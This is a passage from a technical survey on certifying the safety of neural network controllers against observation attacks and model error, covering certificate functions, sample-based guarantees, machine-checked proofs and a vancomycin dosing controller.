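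The search is manageable over such short horizons because the attacker can change only a few decisions. In three highway-driving scenarios, TASC explored less than 5% of the full tree of action sequences at the shortest horizon, less than 0.01% at 10 steps and less than 0.001% at 15. Only a few searches reached the limit of 500 states.

The certified radius depended heavily on training. Policies trained without an attacker or against ordinary attacks had no meaningful certificate. The most consistent method combined RADIAL's loss for the whole policy with a second penalty on the bounds of the position estimates. It kept the reward and the certified radius high in all three scenarios, with training attacks of 1 to 3 grey levels out of 255.

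TASC needs a deterministic simulator that it can restart from any state, but it doesn't need equations or a learned model. Its certificate covers one starting state, whereas VSRL's covers a whole region.

In *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025) came closer to combining the two. They assume that the car's equations of motion are known but the relationship between its state and its camera image is not. A second neural network generates images from the state and extra inputs that represent variations such as lighting. The verifier covers all values of these extra inputs, and any further pixel change of up to ε, at each of K steps.

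The guarantee requires every real image to lie within ε of some image the generator could produce for that state. If real images are always closer than ε, the remaining margin can cover changes an attacker makes to the image. But nobody can prove this assumption, because the true mapping from states to camera images is unknown. The guarantee is also partly statistical, because Ma and colleagues verify a random sample of starting states and infer what share of all starting states is safe. They tested their controllers in simulations of aircraft landing and driving, and on a miniature car on a physical track.

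### When the network only approximates the equations

VSRL's tasks have known equations. The car follows a standard model of steering, and the drones follow the physics of a rigid body with rotors. Wu and colleagues replaced these equations with two-layer networks, with 6 to 16 neurons per layer, and report no bound on the resulting error.

As with CAROL's learned model, a small prediction error can grow over many steps. If each prediction is wrong by at most e and the controlled system multiplies any existing error by at most L, the total error after K steps can reach e(L^K − 1)/(L − 1). With e = 0.001 and K = 50, the bound is 0.01 for L = 0.9 and 1.16 for L = 1.1. The lane-following car has to stay within 0.7 metres of the centre, so an error of 1.16 metres would make the proof useless.

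If the equations are available, a program can bound e. Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe (2023), in *Neural Abstractions*, introduced the idea of using a network together with a proven error bound as a stand-in for known equations. Let f be the true dynamics and N the network. If |f(x) − N(x)| ≤ ε for every state x in a region, then every trajectory of f that stays in the region is also a trajectory of

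x′ = N(x) + d, with |d| ≤ ε.

The error becomes a disturbance d that an imaginary opponent chooses at each step. A controller that is safe in the network against every such d is also safe under the true equations.

*Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* (Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues, 2025) introduces a much faster way to prove the bound. The method divides the region into boxes and, in each box, encloses f between two parallel linear functions. For example, let f(x) = x² for x between 0 and 1, and let the network be a single ReLU, which outputs x on this range. The tangent to f at the midpoint is x − 0.25, and f lies on or above this line, by at most 0.25. So f lies between x − 0.25 and x, and the network's error is at most 0.25. This bound is exact because at x = 0.5 the network outputs 0.5 and f is 0.25.

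The enclosure is often too loose to show immediately whether the error stays within ε. The verifier then returns a point where the error might exceed ε, and the program evaluates the real equation there. If the error does exceed ε, the point is a counterexample. Otherwise, the program splits the box and tries again.

The method certified networks with three layers of 64 neurons on all ten benchmarks, taking 95 seconds for a spacecraft model with seven variables. An older approach based on an exact solver timed out after an hour on eight of the ten. VSRL's car tasks are small enough that a similar check might be feasible. The 3D quadrotor, with 12 state variables and four actions, is much larger than the benchmarks.

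Mathiesen and colleagues also tested a network that predicts the next 50 steps of a simple system. Its mean squared error on validation data was 0.002, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.045. The verifier certified 99.03% of the region but found 29 points where the error was greater than 0.1, so a low average error in testing does not guarantee a small error everywhere.

A larger network can fit the equations more closely, which makes ε smaller, but its bounds are looser when a verifier chains it over many steps. Some methods avoid this tradeoff by bounding the equations directly. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) does this for certificates with no fixed horizon.

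Errors can be treated the same way when the network is the controller. Model predictive control chooses each action by planning several steps ahead, which can be too slow in real time, so engineers sometimes train a network to imitate it. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) treats the network's imitation error as a disturbance to the control input. If the original controller can tolerate disturbances up to a certain size, and a verifier proves that the network's error never exceeds that size, the original's safety and stability guarantees also apply to the network.

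### When there are only data

All of these bounds require equations, or at least reliable upper and lower limits on their values. A finite set of measurements cannot bound the error between the measured points without a further assumption, such as a limit on how fast the error can change. Even with such a limit, a grid with ten values for each of the 3D quadrotor's 12 state variables would have a trillion points.

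Mathiesen and colleagues trained a network with 4.2 million parameters on trajectories of a chaotic system, then proved that it differs by at most 0.6 from a copy 98% smaller. The proof took 89 hours. It limits the copy's error relative to the large network, but the large network's own error relative to the chaotic system still has no proven limit.

*Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (Ma, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) provides a statistical guarantee instead. Its method, ReCORS, learns a model from data and trains the controller over a gradually increasing horizon, as VSRL does. It then applies conformal prediction, the ranking method described for CAROL, to 1,000 calibration runs to set an error margin for each step. A new run should stay within all the margins with 90% probability. The verifier widens the model's predictions by these margins and checks 2,000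 new starting states.

If the check succeeds for a share v of N starting states, the theorem guarantees that a run is safe for K steps with a probability of at least

(v − √(ln(2/δ) / 2N)) (1 − α)(1 − δ).

Here α = 0.1 is the chance that a run leaves the margins, and δ = 0.05 allows for an unlucky sample of starting states. Even if all 2,000 checks succeed, the guaranteed probability is only (1 − 0.030) × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 83%. Certifying a higher probability would require a smaller α, and so wider margins and usually a shorter horizon.

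The theorem also assumes that the 90% holds for every starting state, but conformal prediction guarantees it only on average over starting states. Subtracting α from the first bracket instead of multiplying by 1 − α would repair the argument and lower the 83% by only about 0.3 percentage points.

On CartPole, ReCORS gave useful guarantees for at least 50 steps, while none of the five baselines did so beyond 20. Two baselines matched its horizon on the quadrotor tasks, but only because their drones had learned to stay in place, which earned almost no reward.

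Like VSRL, ReCORS does not model an observation adversary. An attacker could also break conformal prediction's requirement that new runs resemble the calibration runs. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) warns that data from feedback-controlled systems often violate this requirement even without an attack.

A robot can also renew a short certificate as it moves. Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning*, built a verifier fast enough to run inside a robot's planner. Each time the robot replans, the verifier starts from a box around the estimated current state and computes every state the new plan could lead to. The box can allow for a bounded sensor error at that moment. They tested the planner on simulated drones and on a physical robot that pushes a T-shaped block. Each certificate covers only the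 current plan, and finding a safe plan now doesn't guarantee that the robot will find another when it next replans.

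## Certificate functions when the environment is known only from samples

VSRL follows the system forward one step at a time, so its bounds loosen and its proofs stop after at most 80 steps. A certificate function avoids this problem by assigning a number to every state, so the verifier only has to check how that number changes over a single step. If the check succeeds in every state, the result holds for runs of any length.

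The idea has two precedents, which Abate (2025) describes in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*. Control engineers prove that a system settles by finding a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that keeps decreasing. Computer scientists prove that a program terminates by finding a ranking function, which decreases at every step and cannot decrease forever.

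### Barrier functions and ranking supermartingales

A barrier function B separates the states that the system can reach from the unsafe ones. It has to meet three conditions:

1. B is zero or positive in every starting state.
2. B is negative in every unsafe state.
3. If B is zero or positive now, it is still zero or positive after the next step.

The car on the cambered road, where s′ = 2s + a, has a simple barrier function if its policy steers twice as hard as before, so that the action is −2 times the observed position. If the attacker can shift each reading by an amount δ of up to 0.1 metres, the next state is 2s − 2(s + δ) = −2δ, which is at most 0.2 metres from the centre wherever the car was before. If the car starts at the centre and must stay within 0.7 metres of it, B(s) = 0.2 − |s| meets all three conditions, and the guarantee has no time limit. The original policy, a = −s, has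 no barrier function under this attack, because the errors in its readings add up until the car leaves the safe region.

A ranking supermartingale proves that an agent reaches a goal in a random environment. It gives each state s a nonnegative rank V(s). In every state outside the goal, the expected rank must fall by at least a fixed amount c > 0 in the next step. From state s, the agent then reaches the goal with probability 1, in an expected number of steps of at most V(s)/c.

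The proof uses the sum of the rank and c times the number of steps taken so far. This sum is never negative, and it is a supermartingale, meaning that it never rises on average. By a standard theorem, the probability that a nonnegative supermartingale ever reaches a level λ is at most its starting value divided by λ. In a run that never reached the goal, the sum would pass every level, so such runs have probability 0.

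### Certificates for known dynamics

Certificate functions are hard to find by hand, so researchers train neural networks to represent them. *Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales* (Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues, 2021) does this for ranking supermartingales, in stochastic environments with neural network policies. Usually, a learner trains the certificate, and often the policy too, on sampled states. A verifier then searches for a state that breaks one of the certificate's conditions. If the verifier finds one, the learner adds it to the training data and trains again.

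The verifier needs the environment's equations to compute where each state leads. *Learning Provably Stabilizing Neural Controllers for Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems*, a 2022 paper that uses this loop, lists the dynamics function and the distribution of the random disturbances among the inputs to its algorithm.

*Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (Mandal, Amir and colleagues, 2024) applies the loop to a simulated spacecraft that has to dock with another without breaking a speed limit that decreases as the two get closer. The state consists of two position coordinates and two velocities, and the dynamics are deterministic. The policy is a network with two layers of 20 neurons, and the certificate has two layers of 30.

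The certificate V combines the two kinds of function. It is at most 1 in every starting state and above 1 in every unsafe state. Whenever the spacecraft is outside the goal and V is at most 1, V falls by at least 10⁻⁷ per step. The spacecraft therefore never enters an unsafe state, and it eventually docks.

This direct approach produced a verified certificate only once in 25 attempts of up to 12 hours each. To improve it, Mandal and colleagues first fixed the certificate's values in the goal and unsafe regions by hand, so the network had less to learn. This worked for starting positions up to three metres from the target along each axis. They then trained a series of policies and certificates, each bringing the spacecraft into the region the next one covers. Five stages extended the range to 11 metres in about 5.7 hours, counting only the fastest of five attempts at each stage.

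The proof does not show that docking happens soon, because at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per step, V would take 110 million steps to fall from 1 to −10, the value fixed for the goal. In simulations, policies of similar size trained in the ordinary way docked in 50 to 60 steps on average.

Verification remains the slowest part, even when the environment's equations are known. Vertovec and colleagues attribute this to the size of the networks and the number of state variables. Their verifier extends CROWN's linear bounds to the gradient of the barrier network, so it can handle larger networks than earlier tools.

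Finding candidate certificates has become easier. In *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026), language models proposed certificates as formulas, along with policies where a system needed one. Automated tools then confirmed every condition for 81 of 105 problems, all with known equations.

Reinforcement learning may already compute something close to a certificate. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 for each step in the goal and 0 elsewhere. The value function, which gives the expected discounted reward from each state, then rises on average as the agent approaches the goal. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) proves that subtracting this function from its highest possible value, 1/(1 − γ), gives a valid rank, provided that the policy reaches the goal with probability 1 and the expected time to get there has an upper limit. Abate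 and colleagues tested this on a small grid world, where they could calculate the value function exactly. A value network trained on samples would contain errors, so someone would still have to check that its rank falls in every state.

### A transition too rare to see

The condition on the expected rank cannot be checked directly when the transition probabilities are unknown. In *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs*, Akshay, Bansal and Mahla (2026) asked whether samples can replace that knowledge. They consider finite-state environments with a fixed policy. The learner can run the policy and observe each next state, but not the probabilities.

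Their first answer is no, and a three-state chain shows why. In its simplest version, the agent always moves from the start to the middle state. From there, at each step, it moves to the goal with probability q and otherwise stays put. The agent eventually reaches the goal with probability 1 if q is positive, however small, but never reaches it if q is 0.

Until the agent makes the rare move to the goal, the samples look the same in both cases. The first sample only takes the agent to the middle state, so the chance of not seeing the move in N samples is (1 − q)^(N−1). To reduce this chance to δ, the learner needs

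N ≥ 1 + log δ / log(1 − q).

With δ = 0.05, this is about 3,000 samples if q is 0.001, and about 3 million if q is 10⁻⁶. Because q can be arbitrarily small, no number of samples based only on the size of the environment and the desired confidence is always enough. Akshay and colleagues conclude that no method can learn a certificate, or check a proposed one, from samples alone with a guaranteed probability of success.

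In the chain, the ranks 2, 1 and 0 for the start, the middle and the goal form a valid certificate if q is positive and an invalid one if q is 0. If the samples don't include the rare move, a checker cannot determine which is the case.

The published proof has a gap in the case of learning. These same ranks are valid for every positive q, so a learner could guess them without taking any samples and be right whenever a certificate exists. A slightly different example closes the gap. In this example, an agent in state A or state B nearly always stays where it is. In one environment, rare moves lead from A to B and from B to the goal, so A needs a higher rank than B. In a second environment, A and B are swapped, so B needs the higher rank. No guess is right in both environments, and the samples are identical until a rare move happens.

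The rare transition that the learner misses in these examples is beneficial, but in a safety problem it can be harmful. Suppose a car skids off the road once in a million steps. If it makes ten decisions a second, it would have to drive for about 83 hours to have a 95% chance of skidding at least once. A model fitted to less data may well leave the skid out. Its probabilities would be wrong by only one in a million, but a proof on this model that the car never leaves the road would not hold for the real car.

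Certificates for expected reward are less sensitive to such omissions. If a skid reduces the reward by 100 units, leaving it out changes the expected reward by only about 0.0001 per step, which hardly matters over a short horizon. But the same omission can invalidate a guarantee that something never happens, or happens with probability 1.

### With a known lower bound on the probabilities

The second answer is more encouraging. Suppose the learner knows a number p_min such that every possible transition has a probability of at least p_min. A transition that has not appeared after many samples is then probably impossible. Akshay and colleagues show that the learner can obtain a certificate in three steps:

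1. Estimate the transition probabilities from samples to get a learned model.
2. Compute the expected number of steps to the goal from each state in that model, and use this as the rank. In the model, it falls by exactly 1 per step on average.
3. Make sure the model is accurate enough for the rank to fall in the true environment as well.

For the third step, let η be the sum of the errors in the model's probabilities and B the highest rank. An error in a probability changes the expected rank by at most that error times B. In the true environment, the expected rank therefore falls by at least 1 − Bη per step, and the certificate is valid if η is less than 1/B.

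Suppose the true probability of the chain's rare move is 0.01, but the learner estimates it as 0.02. In the learned model, the agent needs 50 steps on average to reach the goal from the middle state, so that state has rank 50 and the start has rank 51. In the true environment, the agent moves from rank 50 to rank 0 with probability 0.01, so the expected fall in rank is 0.01 × 50 = 0.5. From the start, the expected fall is 1. The certificate still holds because the expected rank falls from both states, even though the estimate is twice the true value. Dividing 50 by 0.5 gives 100 steps, which is the correct expected time from the middle state.

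The general condition fails in this example, though. The probabilities of moving to the goal and of moving back to the middle state are each off by 0.01, so η is 0.02 and Bη is 51 × 0.02 = 1.02. The formula therefore doesn't guarantee that the rank falls, since it allows a rise of up to 0.02.

Replacing Bη with Bη/2 removes some of this pessimism. The probabilities in each state add up to 1, so any probability that the model gives to the wrong next state is missing from another. The sum η counts both errors, but the expected rank changes by at most B times the misplaced probability, which is at most η/2. For the chain, the new bound guarantees a fall of 0.49, almost the true value.

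A larger error can make a certificate invalid. For example, suppose a robot one step from its goal reaches it with probability f and otherwise slips back a step, from which it always returns. If the model has f = 0.8, the nearer state has rank 1.5 and the farther state has rank 2.5. If the true value is 0.3, the expected rank after a step from the nearer state is 0.7 × 2.5 = 1.75, which is higher than 1.5. The certificate is then invalid, although the robot still reaches its goal with probability 1.

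B depends on the learned model, so the learner does not know in advance how accurate the model has to be. This is where p_min comes in. If D is the largest number of steps on a shortest path to the goal, Akshay and colleagues prove that it is enough to have

η < (p_min/2)^D / D.

Dividing by 2 is necessary because p_min is a lower bound on the true probabilities, and the learned ones can fall somewhat below it. For the chain with a rare move of probability 0.01, the threshold is 0.0000125. The condition η < 1/B would allow an error of about 0.01, roughly 800 times as much.

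The number of samples needed is polynomial in the size of the environment and in D/(p_min/2)^D, so it grows exponentially with D. With p_min = 0.1 and a goal ten steps away, the total error has to be below 10⁻¹⁴. The error of an estimated probability shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so reaching that error would take roughly 10²⁸ samples. The learner doesn't know D either, and may have to assume that it is one less than the number of states.

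Akshay and colleagues leave open whether this exponential growth is necessary, but it seems not to be if the learner can sample from any state directly. They point out that in a finite environment, a policy reaches the goal with probability 1 from every state exactly when a path of possible transitions leads from every state to the goal. A learner that has observed such paths doesn't need to estimate any probabilities. It can assign the rank 1 − (p_min/2)^k to a state that is k observed transitions from the goal. This rank always falls on average, because the agent moves one step closer with probability at least p_min. With 100 states and p_min = 0.01, about 760 samples from each state would reveal the necessary paths with 95% confidence. However, these ranks give a very poor estimate of how long the agent will take to reach the goal.

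Either way, p_min has to come from outside knowledge, such as an understanding of how the system works, because the rarest transition might not have appeared in the samples yet. CAROL's assumed bound on its model's error is the same kind of outside knowledge.

### Seven small environments

Akshay and colleagues tested how well certificates transfer in seven environments, the largest with 100 states. They computed each certificate on one set of probabilities, changed the probabilities slightly, and checked whether the rank still fell. The guaranteed fall in the table is 1 − Bη.

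| Environment | Total error η | Highest rank B | Guaranteed fall | Smallest actual fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle, all forward moves about 0.01 | 0.017 | 200 | −2.33 | 0.50 |
| Cycle, one forward move about 0.01 | 0.020 | 82.5 | −0.65 | 0.78 |
| Cycle, all forward moves about 0.1 | 0.020 | 20 | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| Graph without cycles | 0.010 | 3.1 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Grid world | 0.010 | 5.0 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
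| Chain with backward drift | 0.010 | 15.7 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| 100 states, one rare move | 0.010 | 10,667 | −105.67 | 0.96 |

The certificate remained valid in all seven cases, including the three where the theorem could not guarantee it. In those three, rare moves make the expected time to the goal very long, which increases B and weakens the guarantee for every state. The halved version of the condition would also cover the second cycle, but not the other two cases.

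These experiments tested transfer under small changes to the probabilities, without any learning from samples. It is therefore still unknown how many samples a learner needs in practice, or how often a certificate remains valid despite the larger errors of a model trained on little data.

### Settling for less than certainty

Other methods accept a small chance of failure and so need no p_min. In *Data-Driven Neural Certificate Synthesis*, Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2025) train a certificate on recorded runs of a fixed length. They guarantee, with a chosen confidence, that the certificate will also hold for a new run with at least a stated probability.

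One way to bound the probability that a certificate holds is to track which runs influenced its training. If training on a small subset of the runs would have produced exactly the same certificate, the remaining runs work much like a test that the certificate has passed. The smaller the subset, the stronger the guarantee. Unlike bounds from methods that must cover the state space with samples, this bound does not worsen directly with the number of state variables.

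A very rare transition barely weakens this kind of guarantee because it seldom occurs within a run of limited length. But the guarantee applies only to runs of that length whose starting states come from the same distribution as those of the recorded runs. Rickard and colleagues acknowledge the alternative of testing the recorded runs directly, without a certificate. They consider the certificate useful in itself and hope to use it to design controllers.

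Methods that sample states instead of runs allow a different kind of exception. *Training with Hard Constraints*, a 2026 paper on certificates for continuous-time random systems, explains that these methods guarantee the conditions everywhere except in a small region, which shrinks with more samples. That region could still contain the states that matter most.

For continuous states, some researchers avoid exceptions by assuming a limit on how fast the dynamics can change from one state to another. The survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes barrier functions for unknown systems that combine such a limit with samples on a grid. The limit serves the same purpose as p_min in a finite environment.

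### Adding an observation adversary

The theorems of Akshay and colleagues assume that the policy sees the true state, but the negative result also applies to robustness certificates. Such a certificate must cover an attacker who does nothing, so if samples cannot show that the agent reaches its goal without interference, they cannot establish the certificate either.

The positive result carries over only in part. If an attacker always reports the same false state in the same situation, the policy and attacker together amount to another fixed policy, so the theorem applies to the combination. But a robustness certificate has to cover all allowed attackers at once, so in each state the rank would have to fall for every action that some allowed false observation could cause. Bound propagation can list those actions, as it does in TASC. The inequality for model error would still hold, because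 η already sums the errors for all actions.

A bigger problem is that samples collected without an attacker can omit actions an attacker could cause. In the three-state chain, suppose a false reading in the middle state could make the policy choose an action that always leaves the agent where it is. An attacker who repeated this reading would keep the agent from the goal forever, but the samples would never include that action, so they would not reveal the danger. The learner would have to try every action the attacker could cause in each state, and see enough of the results to rule out rare transitions there too.

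Most of the robots and cars in this literature also have continuous states. Any single next state then often has probability 0, so p_min has no direct equivalent. Dividing the state space into cells would make the number of states finite, but the theorems require transition probabilities that depend only on the current cell, and two states in the same cell can have different ones.

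## Checking certificates by machine: proof checkers and a drug-dosing controller

Many of the guarantees in the previous sections depend on a verifier that looks for a violation and reports that none exists. A mature verifier is a large, heavily optimised program that may contain bugs, and it usually calculates with floating-point numbers, which round results to a fixed number of digits. A bug or a rounding error can lead it to approve an unsafe policy.

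When a verifier reports a violation, it supplies an input that causes the violation, and anyone can check the report by running the network on that input. A report that no violation exists covers infinitely many inputs, so checking it requires a proof. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual solution, in which the verifier produces a proof of its result and a much simpler proof checker confirms it. Users still have to trust the certificate's trusted base, which consists of the checker and everything else the guarantee relies on that no proof covers.

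### When rounding breaks a verified network

A 32-bit floating-point number keeps about seven significant digits. Suppose a neuron computes (16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216. The exact answer is 1, but the computer gets 0 because 16,777,217 needs one more binary digit than the format has and is rounded to 16,777,216. If the computer subtracts first, it gets 1. A verifier that uses exact arithmetic could therefore treat a neuron as switched on when it is switched off in the deployed network.

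*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes two examples of researchers exploiting such differences. Jia and Rinard developed an algorithm that searches for inputs on which rounding makes a network violate a property that a verifier had certified. Zombori and colleagues built networks with a backdoor, a hidden way to make them misbehave, which verifiers that ignore rounding cannot detect. On some benchmarks from the yearly verification competition, verifiers have made the opposite mistake and reported violations that do not occur when the network runs.

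A proof checker that uses exact arithmetic can catch rounding errors in the verifier, but it doesn't stop the robot's computer from rounding. That rounding matters most when the proof has a small margin. Mandal and colleagues' spacecraft certificate requires V to fall by at least 10⁻⁷ per step, but 32-bit numbers just above 1 are 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ apart. If the policy runs in 32-bit arithmetic, a few rounding errors could use up the whole margin.

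### How a verifier proves that no violation exists

No x satisfies both x ≤ 1 and x ≥ 2. To prove this, we can write x ≥ 2 as −x ≤ −2, multiply each inequality by a weight of 1 and add them. The x's cancel, which leaves 0 ≤ −1, which is false. The two weights form a Farkas certificate. To check it, a program only has to confirm that no weight is negative, that the variables cancel and that the right-hand side of the sum is below zero.

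Farkas' lemma guarantees that such weights exist whenever a finite set of linear inequalities has no solution. *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* (Gokavarapu, 2025) shows that a certificate for a problem with n variables needs at most n + 1 nonzero weights, so it can be short even if the problem has thousands of inequalities.

Like its predecessor Reluplex, the verifier Marabou splits a ReLU network into cases. It stops when the linear inequalities in each case contradict each other, and each closed case then gets its own Farkas certificate. Take the earlier network that computes |s| as h₁ + h₂, where h₁ = ReLU(s) and h₂ = ReLU(−s), with s between −0.1 and 0.5. Interval bounds put its output at 0.6 or less. To prove that the output always stays below 0.55, the verifier assumes that it is at least 0.55 and splits on whether the neuron h₁ is active:

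- If h₁ is active, then s ≥ 0 and h₁ = s. The input to h₂ is then at most 0, so h₂ ≤ 0. Adding h₁ − s ≤ 0, s ≤ 0.5, h₂ ≤ 0 and −h₁ − h₂ ≤ −0.55 gives 0 ≤ −0.05.
- If h₁ is inactive, then s ≤ 0 and h₁ ≤ 0. Because s is at least −0.1, the input to h₂ is at most 0.1, so h₂ ≤ 0.1. Adding h₁ ≤ 0, h₂ ≤ 0.1 and −h₁ − h₂ ≤ −0.55 gives 0 ≤ −0.45.

The proof is a tree with one split and a contradiction at the end of each branch. The checker confirms that the branches cover every case, that each derived bound on h₂ follows, and that the sums are right. The check doesn't depend on how the verifier chose where to split.

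The size of a proof, like the number of cases, can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025), in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, add that proof production doesn't support some of a verifier's optimisations, which slows verification. Many verifiers produce no proofs. α,β-CROWN is one of them, according to a comparison by Cordeiro and colleagues, though Marabou does produce proofs. VSRL's safety results come from α,β-CROWN, so accepting them requires trusting that program.

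### A checker written in a theorem prover

Marabou has its own proof checker, but the checker is also a C++ program that uses floating-point numbers. In 2023, Desmartin and colleagues rewrote it in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover. Imandra calculates with exact fractions, and its prover can prove theorems about the checker's actual code.

A year later, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024), in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, had proved several key facts about the new checker:

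- If the checker accepts the weights for a closed case, the linear inequalities in that case have no solution.
- The two sides of a split on a ReLU cover every possibility.
- All eight rules that Marabou uses to derive one bound on a ReLU from another are valid.

They left one theorem for later, that the network has no violation whenever the checker accepts a complete proof. Until somebody proves it, a mistake in the code that connects these parts could in principle let a bad proof through. They also proved only one direction of Farkas' lemma, that a valid certificate rules out a solution. Safety depends on this direction. If the other direction failed, the checker might be unable to confirm some true results, but it would not accept false ones.

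The extra reliability makes checking much slower. In a test with 90 queries about a network that steers a small wheeled robot, Marabou solved the queries and wrote the proofs in about 0.92 seconds. The C++ checker took 0.05 seconds on average and the Imandra checker 106 seconds, about 2,000 times as long. The 2023 version was about 150 times slower than the C++ checker on aircraft collision-avoidance networks, and it checked every proof in less than 40 minutes. Desmartin and colleagues attribute much of the difference to data structures chosen to make theorems easier to prove.

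Both checkers accepted all 90 proofs, so the test contains no example of a mistake that exact arithmetic would have caught. This kind of checking is fast enough for a policy that engineers verify once, before deployment, but it would be too slow for CARRL, which computes new bounds every few milliseconds.

### Newer routes to a checked proof

Gokavarapu's certificates, from December 2025, consist entirely of exact fractions. They can show that a set of inequalities has no solution, or that one inequality follows from others. For example, let x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 1, let zᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ − ¾), and suppose we want to prove that z₁ + z₂ ≤ ½. Each ReLU stays on or below the line ¼xᵢ, so zᵢ − ¼xᵢ ≤ 0. Adding these two inequalities to ¼ times x₁ ≤ 1 and ¼ times x₂ ≤ 1 gives z₁ + z₂ ≤ ½.

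Gokavarapu's checker requires exact fractions because the variables have to cancel completely. To refute 3x ≤ 3 and x ≥ 2, the weights are 1/3 and 1. If a solver rounds 1/3 to 0.3333333, a remainder of −0.0000001x is left, and the checker rejects the certificate. Marabou's format can tolerate small rounding errors because every variable has a lower and an upper limit, so a checker can calculate how large the remainder could be. If x is at most 10, the remainder is at least −0.000001, which is far too close to zero to remove the contradiction.

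The checker confirms only that the conclusion follows from the listed inequalities, so whether those inequalities describe the network has to be checked separately. Gokavarapu's examples have one or two ReLUs and are small enough to work through by hand.

In June 2025, Elboher and colleagues proposed a way to shorten proofs by shrinking the network. Their method merges neurons with similar outputs and replaces their effect on the next layer with an interval. One part of the proof shows that the smaller network is safe, and the other shows that its range of outputs always contains the original network's output. Marabou can already produce the first part. Elboher and colleagues contribute rules for proving the second, and leave implementation and evaluation to future work.

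Their example is a network with five hidden neurons, three of which they merge. The merged neurons contribute between −0.55 and −0.45 to the output. They give the range for the whole output as [−0.05, 0.45], but the correct range is [−0.25, 0.65], because their calculation swaps the two ends of another interval. A program that checked the arithmetic would have rejected the printed range.

Another weakness is that developers usually train a network in a framework such as PyTorch, export it to a file and verify the file, and each conversion can change what the network computes. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, February 2026) addresses this by defining the network once in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant in which a small central program checks every step of a proof. It uses the same definition to run the network, compute its bounds and state theorems about it. An outside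 solver can search for good bounds, and Lean then repeats the calculation to check them.

The examples are small. For 30 queries about networks that classify handwritten digits, the results were as follows:

| Method | Queries certified | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds in Lean | 0 | 6.05 s |
| CROWN bounds in Lean | 6 | 22.60 s |
| CROWN bounds in Lean, with adjusted lines | 6 | 14.21 s |
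| Outside solver, ordinary processor | 13 | 8.39 s |
| Outside solver, graphics card | 13 | 7.67 s |

The outside solver's 13 results count as TorchLean guarantees only once Lean has checked them. Lean's own runs use its built-in floating-point numbers to save time, but the kernel cannot check that arithmetic, so the user still has to trust the rounding. The user also has to trust any calculation done on a graphics card.

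TorchLean also includes a precise model of 32-bit arithmetic, for which George and colleagues proved bounds on the rounding error. Computing with this model is slow. One stage of training a controller together with a Lyapunov function took about 1,212 seconds, compared with 0.015 seconds in Python. The library defines Markov decision processes and can train policies with PPO, but the simulator remains outside Lean, so a theorem about total reward would still need a separate model of the environment.

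In LLM2Cert, an October 2026 system by Cao and colleagues, untrusted language models propose certificates, and solvers or Lean check every condition. If the checking is sound, a wrong proposal wastes computing time but cannot lead to a false guarantee. When a solver does the checking, the user has to trust another large program, while a Lean proof relies on Lean's much smaller kernel. In both cases, the user also has to trust the equations of the system being controlled.

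### Vancomycert: a controller that never overdoses its model patient

The antibiotic vancomycin treats severe infections, but too much can damage the kidneys and too little may not cure the patient. In *Vancomycert*, Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to choose a dose every 12 hours. They proved that the drug's concentration in a mathematical model of the patient never exceeds a safe limit, however long the treatment lasts.

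The network has five inputs: the drug's concentration in the blood, body temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. It has two hidden layers, with 128 and 64 ReLU neurons. Sirman and colleagues trained it by supervised learning, not reinforcement learning, to imitate a hand-written dosing rule, using data from 50 simulated patients treated for 24 days. They suggest a controller trained by reinforcement learning as a next step. The proof would work the same way, since it depends only on the doses the network gives.

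The model treats the body as a single well-mixed volume V. After a dose D, the concentration t hours later is

C(D, t) = D·kₐ / (V(kₐ − kₑ)) · (e^(−kₑt) − e^(−kₐt)),

where kₐ is the rate at which the body absorbs the drug and kₑ the rate at which it eliminates it. The concentration rises to a peak and then falls. The total concentration is the sum over all doses so far. Sirman and colleagues describe this sum as an overestimate, but it is exact when the body eliminates a fixed fraction of the drug per hour, as the model assumes. It therefore adds no safety margin.

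For illustration, let V be 50 litres, kₐ 0.2 per hour, kₑ 0.1 per hour and the safe limit 20 milligrams per litre. A dose then peaks after 6.9 hours, at D/(2V), or 1 milligram per litre for every 100 milligrams given. If c is the concentration just before a dose, the network has to satisfy

c + D/100 ≤ 20.

At a concentration of 8, for example, it may give at most 1,200 milligrams.

This rule covers a single decision, but it is enough to prove that the whole treatment is safe. When a new dose is given, all earlier doses have passed their peaks, so together they contribute at most c from then on. The new dose adds at most 20 − c, so the total stays within the limit until the next dose, when the same argument applies. This works because the effect of each decision fades and the next decision accounts for what remains. CARRL's per-decision certificates do not combine into a guarantee for the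 whole run in this way. Like a barrier function, the argument has no fixed horizon.

The formal theorem has a gap at the start of treatment. The starting concentration affects the size of the first dose, but the total includes only doses that the controller gives, so it leaves out any drug already in the patient's blood. The same reasoning would cover that drug if its concentration is already falling.

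The theorem also does not guarantee that the treatment works. Sirman and colleagues did not evaluate the network's dosing, and a controller that gave almost no antibiotic would satisfy the same property.

### From the verifier to the proof assistant

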